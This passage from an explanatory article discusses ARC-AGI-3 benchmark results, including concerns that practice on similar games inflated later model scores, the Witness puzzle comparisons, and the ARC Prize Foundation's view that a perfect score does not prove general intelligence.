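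Practice may have raised the later scores on ARC-AGI-3 as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also describes results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

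Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the full test came out, when only a few preview games were public, so there was much less opportunity to train it on this kind of game than there was for newer models. Its 0.40% is therefore a better indication of performance on an unfamiliar kind of problem than the newer models' later scores.

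### Why a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence

By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, Astra had already used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in its max-effort run with the adapter, and about half as many per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to separate people from AI for longer, because it thought that even a model that solved a game might need much more exploration than a person.

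The Foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress but did not claim the model was generally intelligent. It had said at the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a fixed goal chosen by the designers, whereas real problems are often open-ended. The Foundation is now exploring how to test whether AI systems can innovate without such a goal and whether they can improve themselves.
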